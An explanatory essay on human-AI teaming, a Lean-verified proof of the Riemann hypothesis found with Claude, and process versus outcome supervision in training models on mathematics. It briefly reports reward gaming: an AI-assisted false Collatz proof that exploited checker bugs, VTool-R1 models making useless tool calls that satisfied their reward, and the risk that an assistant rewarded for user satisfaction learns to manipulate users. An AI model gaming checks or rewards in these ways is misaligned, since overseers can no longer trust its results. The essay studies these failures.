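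Hamade and colleagues propose that a strong player's move is understandable in practice if a weaker player can follow it up well. This lets anyone score part of how an AI plays by its results, without asking for an explanation. Leela's team games revealed a weakness as a partner that its record in ordinary chess could not. But the test works only if the partners in it resemble the people who will later use the system.

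### Predicting when an AI will fail

A partner or supervisor also needs to know when to step in. In *Human control redressed*, Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can foresee an AI's failures as accurately as they can foresee another person's. They used a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags on the moon.

The AI used an unfamiliar method, tending to land outside the flags and slide along the ground into place, whereas people usually steadied the craft above the flags and then came down. The researchers chose an AI that succeeded about as often as the human player, so a difference in skill could not make one easier to predict than the other.

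The 119 participants, all students, first played 30 rounds themselves. They then watched between half and three-quarters of each recorded landing and guessed whether it would succeed. This table shows how often those who knew who was flying guessed correctly:

| | AI flying | Person flying |
|---|---|---|
| Successful landings | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failed landings | 54.2% | 65.9% |

The students did little better than chance at predicting the AI's failed landings, the case in which a supervisor would need to act. Other students who didn't know whether the AI or a person was flying had the same difficulty with the AI, which suggests that the cause was the way it flew, not a prejudice about machines. Both groups thought they had predicted the AI as well as the person, so they had no reason to be more careful with it.

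The experiment shows that playing the game themselves was not enough for the students to predict the AI well. They received no feedback on their guesses, so it doesn't show how well people could learn to predict the AI with practice.

People have a related problem with language models. Nobody can try everything a model can do, so users have to guess the rest from a few answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of such guesses across 79 kinds of task. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. A person who can solve a hard physics problem can almost certainly do simple arithmetic, but a language model's success at one was weaker evidence of success at the other.

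When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions that people chose to give them. After seeing a model answer one question well, people were more willing to trust it with others that it got wrong. Models have improved a great deal since then, and their average accuracy has risen. But users can't tell from average accuracy which of their own questions a model will get wrong.

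### When a more accurate AI hurts the team

What someone has learned about where an AI fails can become outdated when the developer updates the AI. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*.

Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 images, and all 20 mistakes are on blurred ones. Its user has learned to check every blurred image and corrects all 20 mistakes, so the team gets everything right. An update then fixes those mistakes but introduces ten new ones on sharp images. The AI's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. But the user still trusts it on sharp images and misses all ten mistakes, so the team's accuracy falls from 100% to 90%.

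Bansal and colleagues measure an update's *compatibility* as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example, this is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. They found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes prediction tasks. They propose penalising new mistakes more heavily during training than mistakes the old version also made. This may reduce accuracy somewhat, so developers have to decide how much to give up for the sake of existing users.

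The user in the example could also eventually learn the new pattern. Until then, the update would look like an improvement in any test of the AI alone. The same could happen when the makers of mammogram software update its risk scores.

People and AI can also work badly together when the AI has not been updated. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) examined seven clinical studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The final decisions were more accurate than both the doctors' first diagnoses and the AI's answers in only three of the seven studies.

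Campagner and colleagues show mathematically what a team needs in order to beat both its members. If the final decision never departs from an answer on which both agree, two things must be true:

1. When the doctor overrules the AI, the doctor is right more often than wrong.
2. When the doctor gives way to the AI, the AI is right more often than wrong.

In a study of knee scans, the second condition held but the first did not. When doctors kept their own diagnosis against the AI's, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times. They were 76% accurate alone and 77% accurate with the AI's help, while the AI alone was 80% accurate. In a study of bowel lesions, when doctors overruled the AI, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times. They also gained more than they lost by deferring to it. Their accuracy rose from 77% to 80%, although the AI alone was only 73% accurate.

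The less accurate AI was therefore part of the more successful team. This shows that a system's accuracy alone is a poor predictor of how much it will help. Doctors also need some way to tell which of its answers to reject. The comparison does not prove that a weaker AI is a better partner, because the tasks and doctors differed and the AI in the knee study was simulated.

### Can familiarity replace explanation?

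Explanations are one way to help people decide when to trust an AI, but radiologists' experience with heat maps shows that they often don't work well. The philosopher Nathan Wood proposes another basis for trust. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares people who use opaque AI, especially in medicine and war, to the handlers of working dogs. The argument runs as follows:

1. People trust each other, and handlers trust their dogs, without being able to see how the other's mind works. Trust therefore doesn't require transparency.
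2. An explanation can't create trust by itself, because people first have to trust the explanation.
3. Regular use gives people a feel for a system. A pilot may sense that something is wrong with an aircraft before being able to say what, and an engineer who knows more about the design may lack that sense.
4. People who work with opaque AI should therefore train with it until they know its habits, and should take responsibility, as a handler does, for deciding when to let it act.

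In the 2021 Hanabi study, scores rose as people played more games, which suggests they were learning to work with their partners. SmartBot's success also shows that people can work well with a program whose habits they recognise, even if nobody has explained its rules to them.

But familiarity can increase trust without making it more accurate. Wood acknowledges in a footnote that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but don't always predict the animals' behavior as well. Calibrated trust requires accurate predictions. The radiologists who saw ten correct suggestions in a row had become familiar with the AI, which may have made them more likely to accept the wrong suggestions that followed.

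People also become familiar with an AI's behavior only in the situations they have encountered. Go professionals practiced with KataGo for years without discovering its weakness to ring attacks.

A handler's feel for an AI is most likely to be reliable when the same kinds of case come up often and the handler soon finds out whether the AI was right. Hanabi meets both conditions, but in breast screening the results come slowly, and in war a soldier may never learn whether a target was correctly identified. In such work, handlers would need to practise on cases with known answers, including some chosen to make the AI fail, and to repeat this after each update.

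## The Riemann hypothesis: a computer-checked proof too long to read

Hanabi players have to understand a partner's moves to respond to them, but a computer can confirm that a mathematical proof is correct even if nobody understands it. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was about 17 million lines of computer code, with a four-page announcement but no paper to explain the argument. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

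Other mathematicians established within a day that the proof is correct. Working out why it succeeds is taking them longer.

### What the hypothesis states

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

Mathematicians extend the function to every complex number (a number with a real and an imaginary part) except s = 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which they call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of ½, so these zeros all lie on a single line.

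The zeros matter because they control how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, explains that the hypothesis gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can differ from its predicted value. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and the standard formula predicts about 78,628. The hypothesis implies that the error at one million is below 550, and that for larger numbers it can grow only a little faster than the square root of the number.

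Computers had already found more than ten trillion zeros, all on the line. But number theorists have good reason not to rely on such checks. The formula above gives too many primes for every number anyone has tested, yet John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it gives too few for some much larger numbers. A proof avoids this problem because it covers every case.

### How Lean checks a proof

Alpöge's proof is written in Lean, a *proof assistant*, which is a program that checks mathematical arguments expressed in its own precise language. This is a complete Lean proof:

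```
theorem swap_sum (a b : Nat) (h : a = 3) : a + b = b + 3 := by
  rw [h]
  exact Nat.add_comm 3 b
```

The first line states the theorem that if a and b are whole numbers and a is 3, then a + b = b + 3. The second line replaces a with 3, leaving 3 + b = b + 3 to prove. The third line cites a theorem already in Lean's library, that the order of addition doesn't matter, and applies it to 3 and b. If the result did not match that equation exactly, Lean would report an error.

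Lean expands each proof into elementary logical steps, and a part of the program called the *kernel* checks every step against a fixed set of rules. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. One obvious way to cheat is to type "sorry" in place of a proof, which makes Lean treat the theorem as finished (Abramov, 2025, *The Math Is Haunted*). "Sorry" is a placeholder for work in progress, and Lean tracks its use, so anyone checking a proof can find out whether it depends on one.

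Large proofs build on earlier ones. According to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions. People used to write formal proofs by hand. A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had generated in 11 days.

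Lean's kernel checks every step of a proof, so checking a proof in Lean evaluates the method and not only the result. But the steps are so small and numerous that reading them would give a person little idea of the argument, just as reading thousands of KataGo's estimates would not explain why a move is good.

### Four questions about a checked proof

When a paper's proof is described as "checked in Lean", the check may not cover the paper's main theorem. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers of new mathematics. Its models spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, discusses the release in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems, but in about 38 of those cases it did not even state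 the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary.

OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw a paper beside its code could easily assume it did. The difference matters because three papers that had no Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error.

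Buzzard proposed four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Is the proof free of tricks that exploit a bug in the kernel?

Eight days later, Alpöge released his proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the answer to all four questions was yes.

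The formal statement was the easiest part, because Mathlib already contained one that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.

The proof's size made compiling harder. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could not make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Riemann proof is even longer, at 175,187 files, but dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.

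The third question matters because a file could give the name "RiemannHypothesis" to an easier statement and prove that instead. Community members therefore wrote a separate file that used only Mathlib's definitions and stated the hypothesis without proving it. Two independently written tools confirmed that this statement is the same as the one Alpöge's code proves.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also lists every assumption behind the proof. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it contains no "sorry" and no extra assumption that would make the problem easier.

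### Why several programs checked the same proof

The fourth question is about Lean itself. A bug in Lean's kernel could lead it to accept a false proof, and in July 2026 this happened. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that the kernel accepted. The conjecture predicts that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after someone isolated the bug and reported it.

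The false disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separate checker written in a different programming language. Nanoda checked the part that Lean's kernel had missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the disproof happened to exploit both bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean because its developer had copied that part of the design.

Using several checkers therefore helps most when they were written independently, just as a hurricane forecast improves most when the added model makes different mistakes. Keeping the checkers up to date also matters. Nanoda's bug had been fixed a week before Lean's became known, and the current version of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Ramana Kumar, who published the disproof, could not rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug. An AI rewarded for getting a proof accepted may find a weakness in the checker,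 as the attacker did in KataGo.

For the Riemann proof, the communities used Lean's official kernel, nanoda and several other programs. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. All the programs worked from an exported list of logical steps, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not interfere. Checking this list was surprisingly quick, taking nanoda 28 minutes on Sutherland's machine and con-leche just over three.

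Another Lean bug appeared more worrying. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026), published by the security company Trail of Bits, shows Lean displaying blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof only a few lines long. The proof exploited a fault in the function Lean uses to extract part of a text string. The function mishandled requests for one character at an extremely distant position. The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof.

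The bug does not undermine the proof, though, because it was outside the kernel, as Ilunga makes clear, and the other checkers did not depend on the faulty version. Nanoda does not run on Lean, and Sutherland built con-leche with Lean 4.36.0, which includes the fix. An error in the proof would have gone undetected only if all of these programs had missed it, each for different reasons.

### What people still have to read

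No checker can verify that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor therefore advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if AI writes the proofs. Buzzard shows how easily a statement can go wrong with the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. A version that leaves out "positive" looks right and compiles, but is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

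For the Riemann hypothesis, the key definition in Mathlib takes up only two lines of code. It covers every complex number s that meets three conditions:

1. ζ(s) = 0
2. s is not a negative even number
3. s is not 1

The hypothesis is true if every such number has a real part of ½.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests the effect of removing each condition. Without the condition about negative even numbers, the statement would be false, since ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½.

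The condition that s is not 1 excludes a point where the zeta function has no value. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, however, and Lean's rule that 1/0 equals 0 happens to give the zeta function a value of about −0.977 there. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll constructed Mathlib's version of the function and describe the work in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The formal statement that Loeffler first announced did not include the condition. Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out that if the arbitrary value had been 0, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Since the value is not 0, one can prove in Lean that the condition makes no difference.

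A valid proof rules out this kind of mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement, but not a mistake that makes the theorem too easy to prove. For example, if Mathlib had defined a zeta function that was never zero, the hypothesis would hold trivially. But Mathlib contains proofs of many known facts about its zeta function, including its zeros at the negative even numbers, so someone would have noticed an error like that.

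Alpöge's code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are distributed by the remainder they leave when divided by a given number. The release supplies its own statements of these results, so fewer people had examined those statements beforehand. Everything specific to the theorems, including Mathlib's definition, comes to about twenty lines.

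Other theorems require much more reading. Buzzard notes that a Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. When he wrote, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

### When the code and the paper prove different things

A formal proof often accompanies a written one, but *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that checking the formal proof does not always check the written one, even when both are about the same theorem.

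They start with a simple example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. They gave a chatbot, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, a "proof" based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². This factorisation is wrong, because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the factorisation equals −1. The correct one is (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the chatbot to write their argument in Lean, but it used the correct factors and returned a valid proof. Lean accepted the code, but the argument they had asked the chatbot to translate was still wrong.

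The researchers then examined a proof that OpenAI announced in September 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI proved that a smooth flow can develop an infinite value in a finite time. It published a paper and Lean files that it described as formalising the paper's results.

Lemma 8.6 in the paper is about an equation of the form Nφ = F. Here F is a known function on a two-dimensional surface, and N measures how fast the unknown function φ changes in one fixed direction. The lemma limits the size of φ and its first m derivatives by using the derivatives of F. The paper and the code give different limits:

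- **Paper:** ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- **Lean:** ‖φ‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

The double bars stand for the largest value reached by a function or any of its derivatives up to the order shown. C and K are constants that may depend on m. The paper therefore needs four extra derivatives of F, while the Lean code needs five.

Both arguments break F down into waves of different frequencies. If F is smooth, its high-frequency waves are small. But solving the equation can enlarge a wave in proportion to its frequency, and taking m derivatives enlarges it further. With four extra derivatives, the waves still shrink like 1/frequency³, and with five, like 1/frequency⁴. In two dimensions the total is finite as long as the power is greater than 2, so either approach works. But the code requires five extra derivatives where the paper requires only four, so it proves a weaker lemma.

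A mathematician who wanted to use the stronger lemma from the paper could not rely on the Lean check. This doesn't mean that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues explicitly don't claim that it is. The main theorem isn't in doubt either, because the Lean proof is valid from start to finish. The researchers also found that the code replaces a bound on pressure elsewhere in the paper with a different bound and a different argument.

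They also prove that no program can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in every case. This result covers all possible texts, and particular passages can be much easier. When they asked a chatbot to compare the two versions, it found the mismatch in Lemma 8.6 in less than four minutes.

Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, had AI agents compare another formal proof with the papers behind it. The code follows the same broad strategy as the papers, but some of its intermediate results apply only to the special curves the proof needs. Asher found no mathematical errors in the papers or the code, but the differences matter to anyone who hopes to use the Lean files as a library of the original results.

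The Riemann proof did not have this problem at first, because it had no written version. As people write explanations of Alpöge's code, there is a risk that those explanations will not be faithful to the formal proof, in the sense that term is used for AI systems' own explanations.

### Does a proof have to be understood?

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight as well as certainty. They say proof differs from other evidence because mathematicians, who often take a colleague's word for a result, can in principle go through the proof and see for themselves that the result is true. To do this, they need a proof they can understand and share. A computer can check a formal proof even if no one understands it, so a person who accepts the result is relying on a machine's report.

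Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, makes a similar point in the essay for Proofs and Prompts. He believes theorems that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He would not say he knows OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

This authority is unusual, however, because anyone can test it. Sutherland published the exported proof with instructions for checking it on a computer with about 50 gigabytes of memory. Someone who runs the check no longer has to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Sutherland, only the checking program, though they will not learn why the hypothesis is true.

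The computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised an older version of the objection in 1979, when they criticised attempts to prove that computer programs work correctly. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other people read the proof, discuss it and use the result in their own work, and that nobody would do this with an enormous proof about a piece of software. They also argued that somebody has to turn an informal idea of what a program should do into a formal specification, and no proof can show that this was done correctly.

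Specification is much less of a problem for the Riemann hypothesis. A specification for air traffic control software might be as long and confusing as the software itself, but the Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one sentence, which mathematicians have studied for over 150 years.

A program that checks the proof must itself be checked, which starts a regress. Con-leche's own correctness proof depends on set theory, which mathematicians already rely on, and on the software and hardware that checked it. This still requires trust, but less than a referee's reading of a long paper would. De Toffoli and Duede themselves point out that published proofs often have gaps and small mistakes.

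DeMillo and Lipton's objection about usefulness is harder to apply here, because the theorem is useful before anyone understands the proof. Many published results assume that the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised form is true. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number n is prime. If the generalised hypothesis holds, running the test with every base up to 2(ln n)² is enough, which for a 100-digit number means about 106,000 bases. Computers could already run the test, but until November 2026 nobody had proved that this many bases would always be enough. Programmers can now rely on that guarantee without knowing anything about Alpöge's argument.

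Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, values mathematics most for its consistency and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. A checked proof provides both. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson takes a position between the two sides in a post summarised by Torres. He regards a Lean certificate as the strongest check available, but says 17 million lines of code will not satisfy mathematicians and expects extracting the ideas to take years.

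The certificate is enough for someone who wants to use the theorem, but adapting the method to another problem, or seeing what it reveals about prime numbers, requires an explanation. De Toffoli and Duede are right that the original release did not provide one, but calling it an empty triumph overlooks what the certificate made possible immediately and assumes that the explanation will not follow.

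### Mapping the proof

Alpöge's announcement, quoted at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), gives some idea of where the argument came from. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the Riemann hypothesis for a different number system, and Sergei Stepanov found a particularly simple proof. His method counts how many times an expression equals zero at the same point, and this count has no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge saw how combining two ideas might get around this in a simplified setting, and guided Claude towards a similar situation for the full problem.

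Claude then went well beyond what he had expected by suggesting a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over the primes up to X, the chain would have about √X links, so the primes up to one million would require about a thousand. Alpöge expected this detail alone to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He also expected a much simpler proof to follow, "likely immediately".

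According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, only one of the original code files contained any comments to help readers. Volunteers started a project called rh-trim to map and shorten the proof. They found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools it depends on, many of them established theories that Mathlib did not yet include. Automatically deleting unused code could remove at most about 8%, and the reduced version never compiled.

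Bartosz Naskręcki's *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components. Its outline has three stages:

1. The chains of theta lifts and other tools from number theory show that certain sums over primes stay below a limit throughout long ranges of numbers.
2. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line, it would push those sums over the limit. There are therefore no zeros there.
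3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left either, apart from the trivial ones.

Almost all the difficulty is in the first stage. Naskręcki had Lean check the other two separately, with the limit on the sums as an explicit assumption. This lets a mathematician study a manageable part of the proof without first understanding all of it.

Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a guide to the proof, written like an ordinary mathematics paper. The draft, written with the help of three AI systems, was 265 pages long by November 22. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two further estimates. The main inequality depends on thirteen assumptions, none of which the guide fully proves. Rubinstein notes which steps rely on the Lean code and lists what still needs to be written, so readers can tell how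 much of the argument they have seen.

The largest simplification came on November 25, five days after the release, when Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, published two rewritten versions of the proof. The compact one has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. The other has about 300,000 lines and includes explanations and a guide for human readers. Both prove the same five theorems as Alpöge's code. Rubinstein ran six checkers on the compact version, and all accepted it.

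Jay estimates that the compact version would correspond to a written argument of under 1,300 pages, assuming the same ratio of code to prose as in the original. That is still very long, but a team of specialists could realistically read it. It is too early to say how much of this code other mathematicians can reuse. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports large-scale formalisation but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

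The rewriting shows that the argument did not have to be as complicated as the first proof's length suggested. Claude had found a proof that worked, and Lean's check did not reward it for finding a short one. Once people asked for a shorter and clearer version, Claude helped to produce it within days, and the same checkers could confirm that it was still a proof.

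## Training models on mathematics: marking the answer, the steps or the clarity

Lean can check every step of a formal proof, but language models write most of their mathematics in ordinary words, which it cannot check. Developers who train these models therefore have to choose whether to mark the final answer, each step, or how easily a checker can follow the solution. The choice affects how the models solve problems as well as how many they get right.

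### One problem, three solutions

Much of this training uses *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a marking scheme gives each one a score, called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make solutions like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Outcome supervision* marks only the final answer, while *process supervision* marks each step.

Suppose a baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each, burns 3 rolls and sells the rest for £2 each. How much money does the baker take?

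| Solution | Rolls baked | Rolls left | Money | Reward for the answer | Rewards for the steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound steps | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 − 3 = 21 | 21 × 2 = 42 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Two errors that cancel | 4 × 6 = 26 | 26 − 3 = 21 | 21 × 2 = 42 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Wrong at the last step | 4 × 6 = 24 | 24 − 3 = 21 | 21 × 2 = 44 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

The last calculation in the second solution is correct by itself, but it gets no marks because the step marking here follows the common rule of counting everything from the first mistake onwards as wrong.

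Outcome supervision rewards the bad arithmetic in the second solution as much as the good arithmetic in the first. It also discourages the two correct steps in the third solution along with the mistake. Process supervision avoids both problems, but someone has to judge every step, whereas a simple program can compare 42 with an answer key.

### The case for marking steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun make a general case for process supervision in *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022), an essay for Ought, which developed the research assistant Elicit. They point out that people often trust a plan before seeing any results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and how it would unfold, not because they had seen many similar telescopes work.

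Stuhlmüller and Byun want designers to build AI systems that break a long task into short steps that each make sense on their own. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, for example, a system could search for studies, discard those with the wrong kind of patient or a high risk of bias, and summarise the rest. A person could judge each step without already knowing whether the supplements work.

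They give two main reasons for doing this. First, for many important tasks, such as predicting the effects of a policy over 30 years, the outcome comes too late to train on. Second, when an outcome is available, its measure is usually a proxy, so a capable system may learn to raise the measure without achieving the goal.

Ivan Vendrov replied that a process with many parts can be just as hard to understand as a system trained on outcomes. Someone who knows what outcome a system was trained for, and in what environment, may predict its failures better than someone reading thousands of lines of hand-written code. Automatically finding inputs that break a system is also probably easier when the system is learned than when it is hand-written. Vendrov therefore thinks people with limited time for supervision might do better to spend it specifying the outcome more carefully.

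The history of KataGo partly supports each side. Researchers used automatic search to find its weakness to ring attacks, as Vendrov would expect. But knowing that KataGo was trained to win at Go had not helped anyone predict the weakness.

Process supervision can also discourage good steps when the supervisor knows less than the system. A Go teacher who rewarded only moves with a familiar purpose might have marked down AlphaGo's move 37. Stuhlmüller and Byun accept that training a whole system for one final score will almost always produce a better score. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained this way have already replaced those built from understandable parts.

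### Right answers with wrong steps

School mathematics is a good place to compare the two kinds of supervision, because the answers are known and people can judge the steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison on a language task. They measured two kinds of error:

- **Answer error** is the share of problems with a wrong final answer.
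- **Reasoning error** is the share of correctly answered problems in which at least one step is wrong.

The researchers trained some models using only final answers and others to imitate complete solutions written by people. At test time, each model generated 96 solutions per problem. The researchers then chose one either by a majority vote on the answer or with a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict whether a solution is correct.

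| Training | How the solution was chosen | Answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Training on final answers produced almost as many correct answers and needed far less human writing, but more of those correct answers came with faulty reasoning. The size of the difference is uncertain because the human raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would fall to 7.9% if it included only errors that both raters noticed, and rise to 31.7% if it included every error that at least one rater noticed.

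In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model must work out how many masks he uses in two days. A model trained on final answers correctly multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6, then doubled it to reach the correct answer of 12, but explained the doubling by saying that "there are 2 days in a day".

Unexpectedly, reward models trained only on whether the final answer was right agreed with human marks for the steps 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the answer labels they had been trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step was easier for the reward model than working out the answer. Using such a reward model to train the solver, instead of rewarding correct answers directly, cut reasoning error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

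Marking outcomes may work less well outside mathematics, because wrong steps more often lead to a good score there. For example, an assistant rewarded for satisfied users might learn to manipulate them. If users instead rated each action as it happened, the assistant would gain nothing from changing what they will want later. Uesato and colleagues conclude that marking outcomes is appropriate when success can be measured reliably and completely, and that marking the process is usually better otherwise.

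Models with fewer reasoning errors also made it easier to tell which answers to trust. When the system could decline the 30% of problems on which the reward model was least confident, the rate of wrong answers fell about fivefold for models trained on human solutions, but only threefold for models trained on final answers.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder competition problems and much more human marking. Their labellers marked about 800,000 steps. One reward model learned from these marks and another from final answers. Each then had to pick the best of many solutions to the same problem.

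The step-trained model scored a solution by estimating the chance that each step was right and multiplying those estimates. If it gave the three steps of the baker's third solution 0.99, 0.98 and 0.05, the product would be about 0.05, so one bad step would be enough to give the whole solution a low score.

The model trained on step marks picked solutions with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers. Lightman and colleagues think the step marks helped because they show where a solution goes wrong. On a hard problem nearly every solution contains a mistake, so a model learns very little from a mark that covers only the final answer.

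The two large reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the comparison between them was unfair. The researchers therefore ran a smaller experiment in which only the marks differed, and training on step marks still worked better. Human marking would have cost too much, so they used the large step-trained model to mark the solutions.

Developers call the performance they lose by choosing a safer method an *alignment tax*. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes the tax here as negative, because marking the steps produced both better answers and reasoning that people had approved. But the experiment used the reward models only to choose between finished solutions. It did not train the solver to raise its scores from those models, so the solver could not have learned to exploit their mistakes.

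### Why DeepSeek went back to marking answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how that problem led the Chinese company DeepSeek to go back to marking answers. DeepSeek used simple rules to give the model's first version, R1-Zero, one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions, and the algorithm compared their rewards:

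advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

A positive advantage makes a solution more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is about +3.9, so a rare success on a hard problem has a large effect.

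Training that marked only R1-Zero's answers raised its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition with whole-number answers, from 15.6% to 77.9%. This training also improved the model's method. Its written reasoning grew longer, and it began to go back over earlier steps and try other approaches.

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this work because it had found that large-scale training exploits their mistakes, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power. The developers also suspected that copying human reasoning would keep the model from finding better methods that people don't use.

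Rewards for intermediate steps have gone wrong in other projects. *VTool-R1* (2025) trained models to use software tools while answering questions about charts and tables. When the developers penalised incorrect tool use, the models stopped using tools. When they rewarded successful tool use, the models made tool calls that met the criteria but did not help them answer the questions.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by marking only its answers, and the model's reasoning became hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of examples of more readable reasoning and added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. The reward lowered performance slightly, but DeepSeek kept it because people preferred the result.

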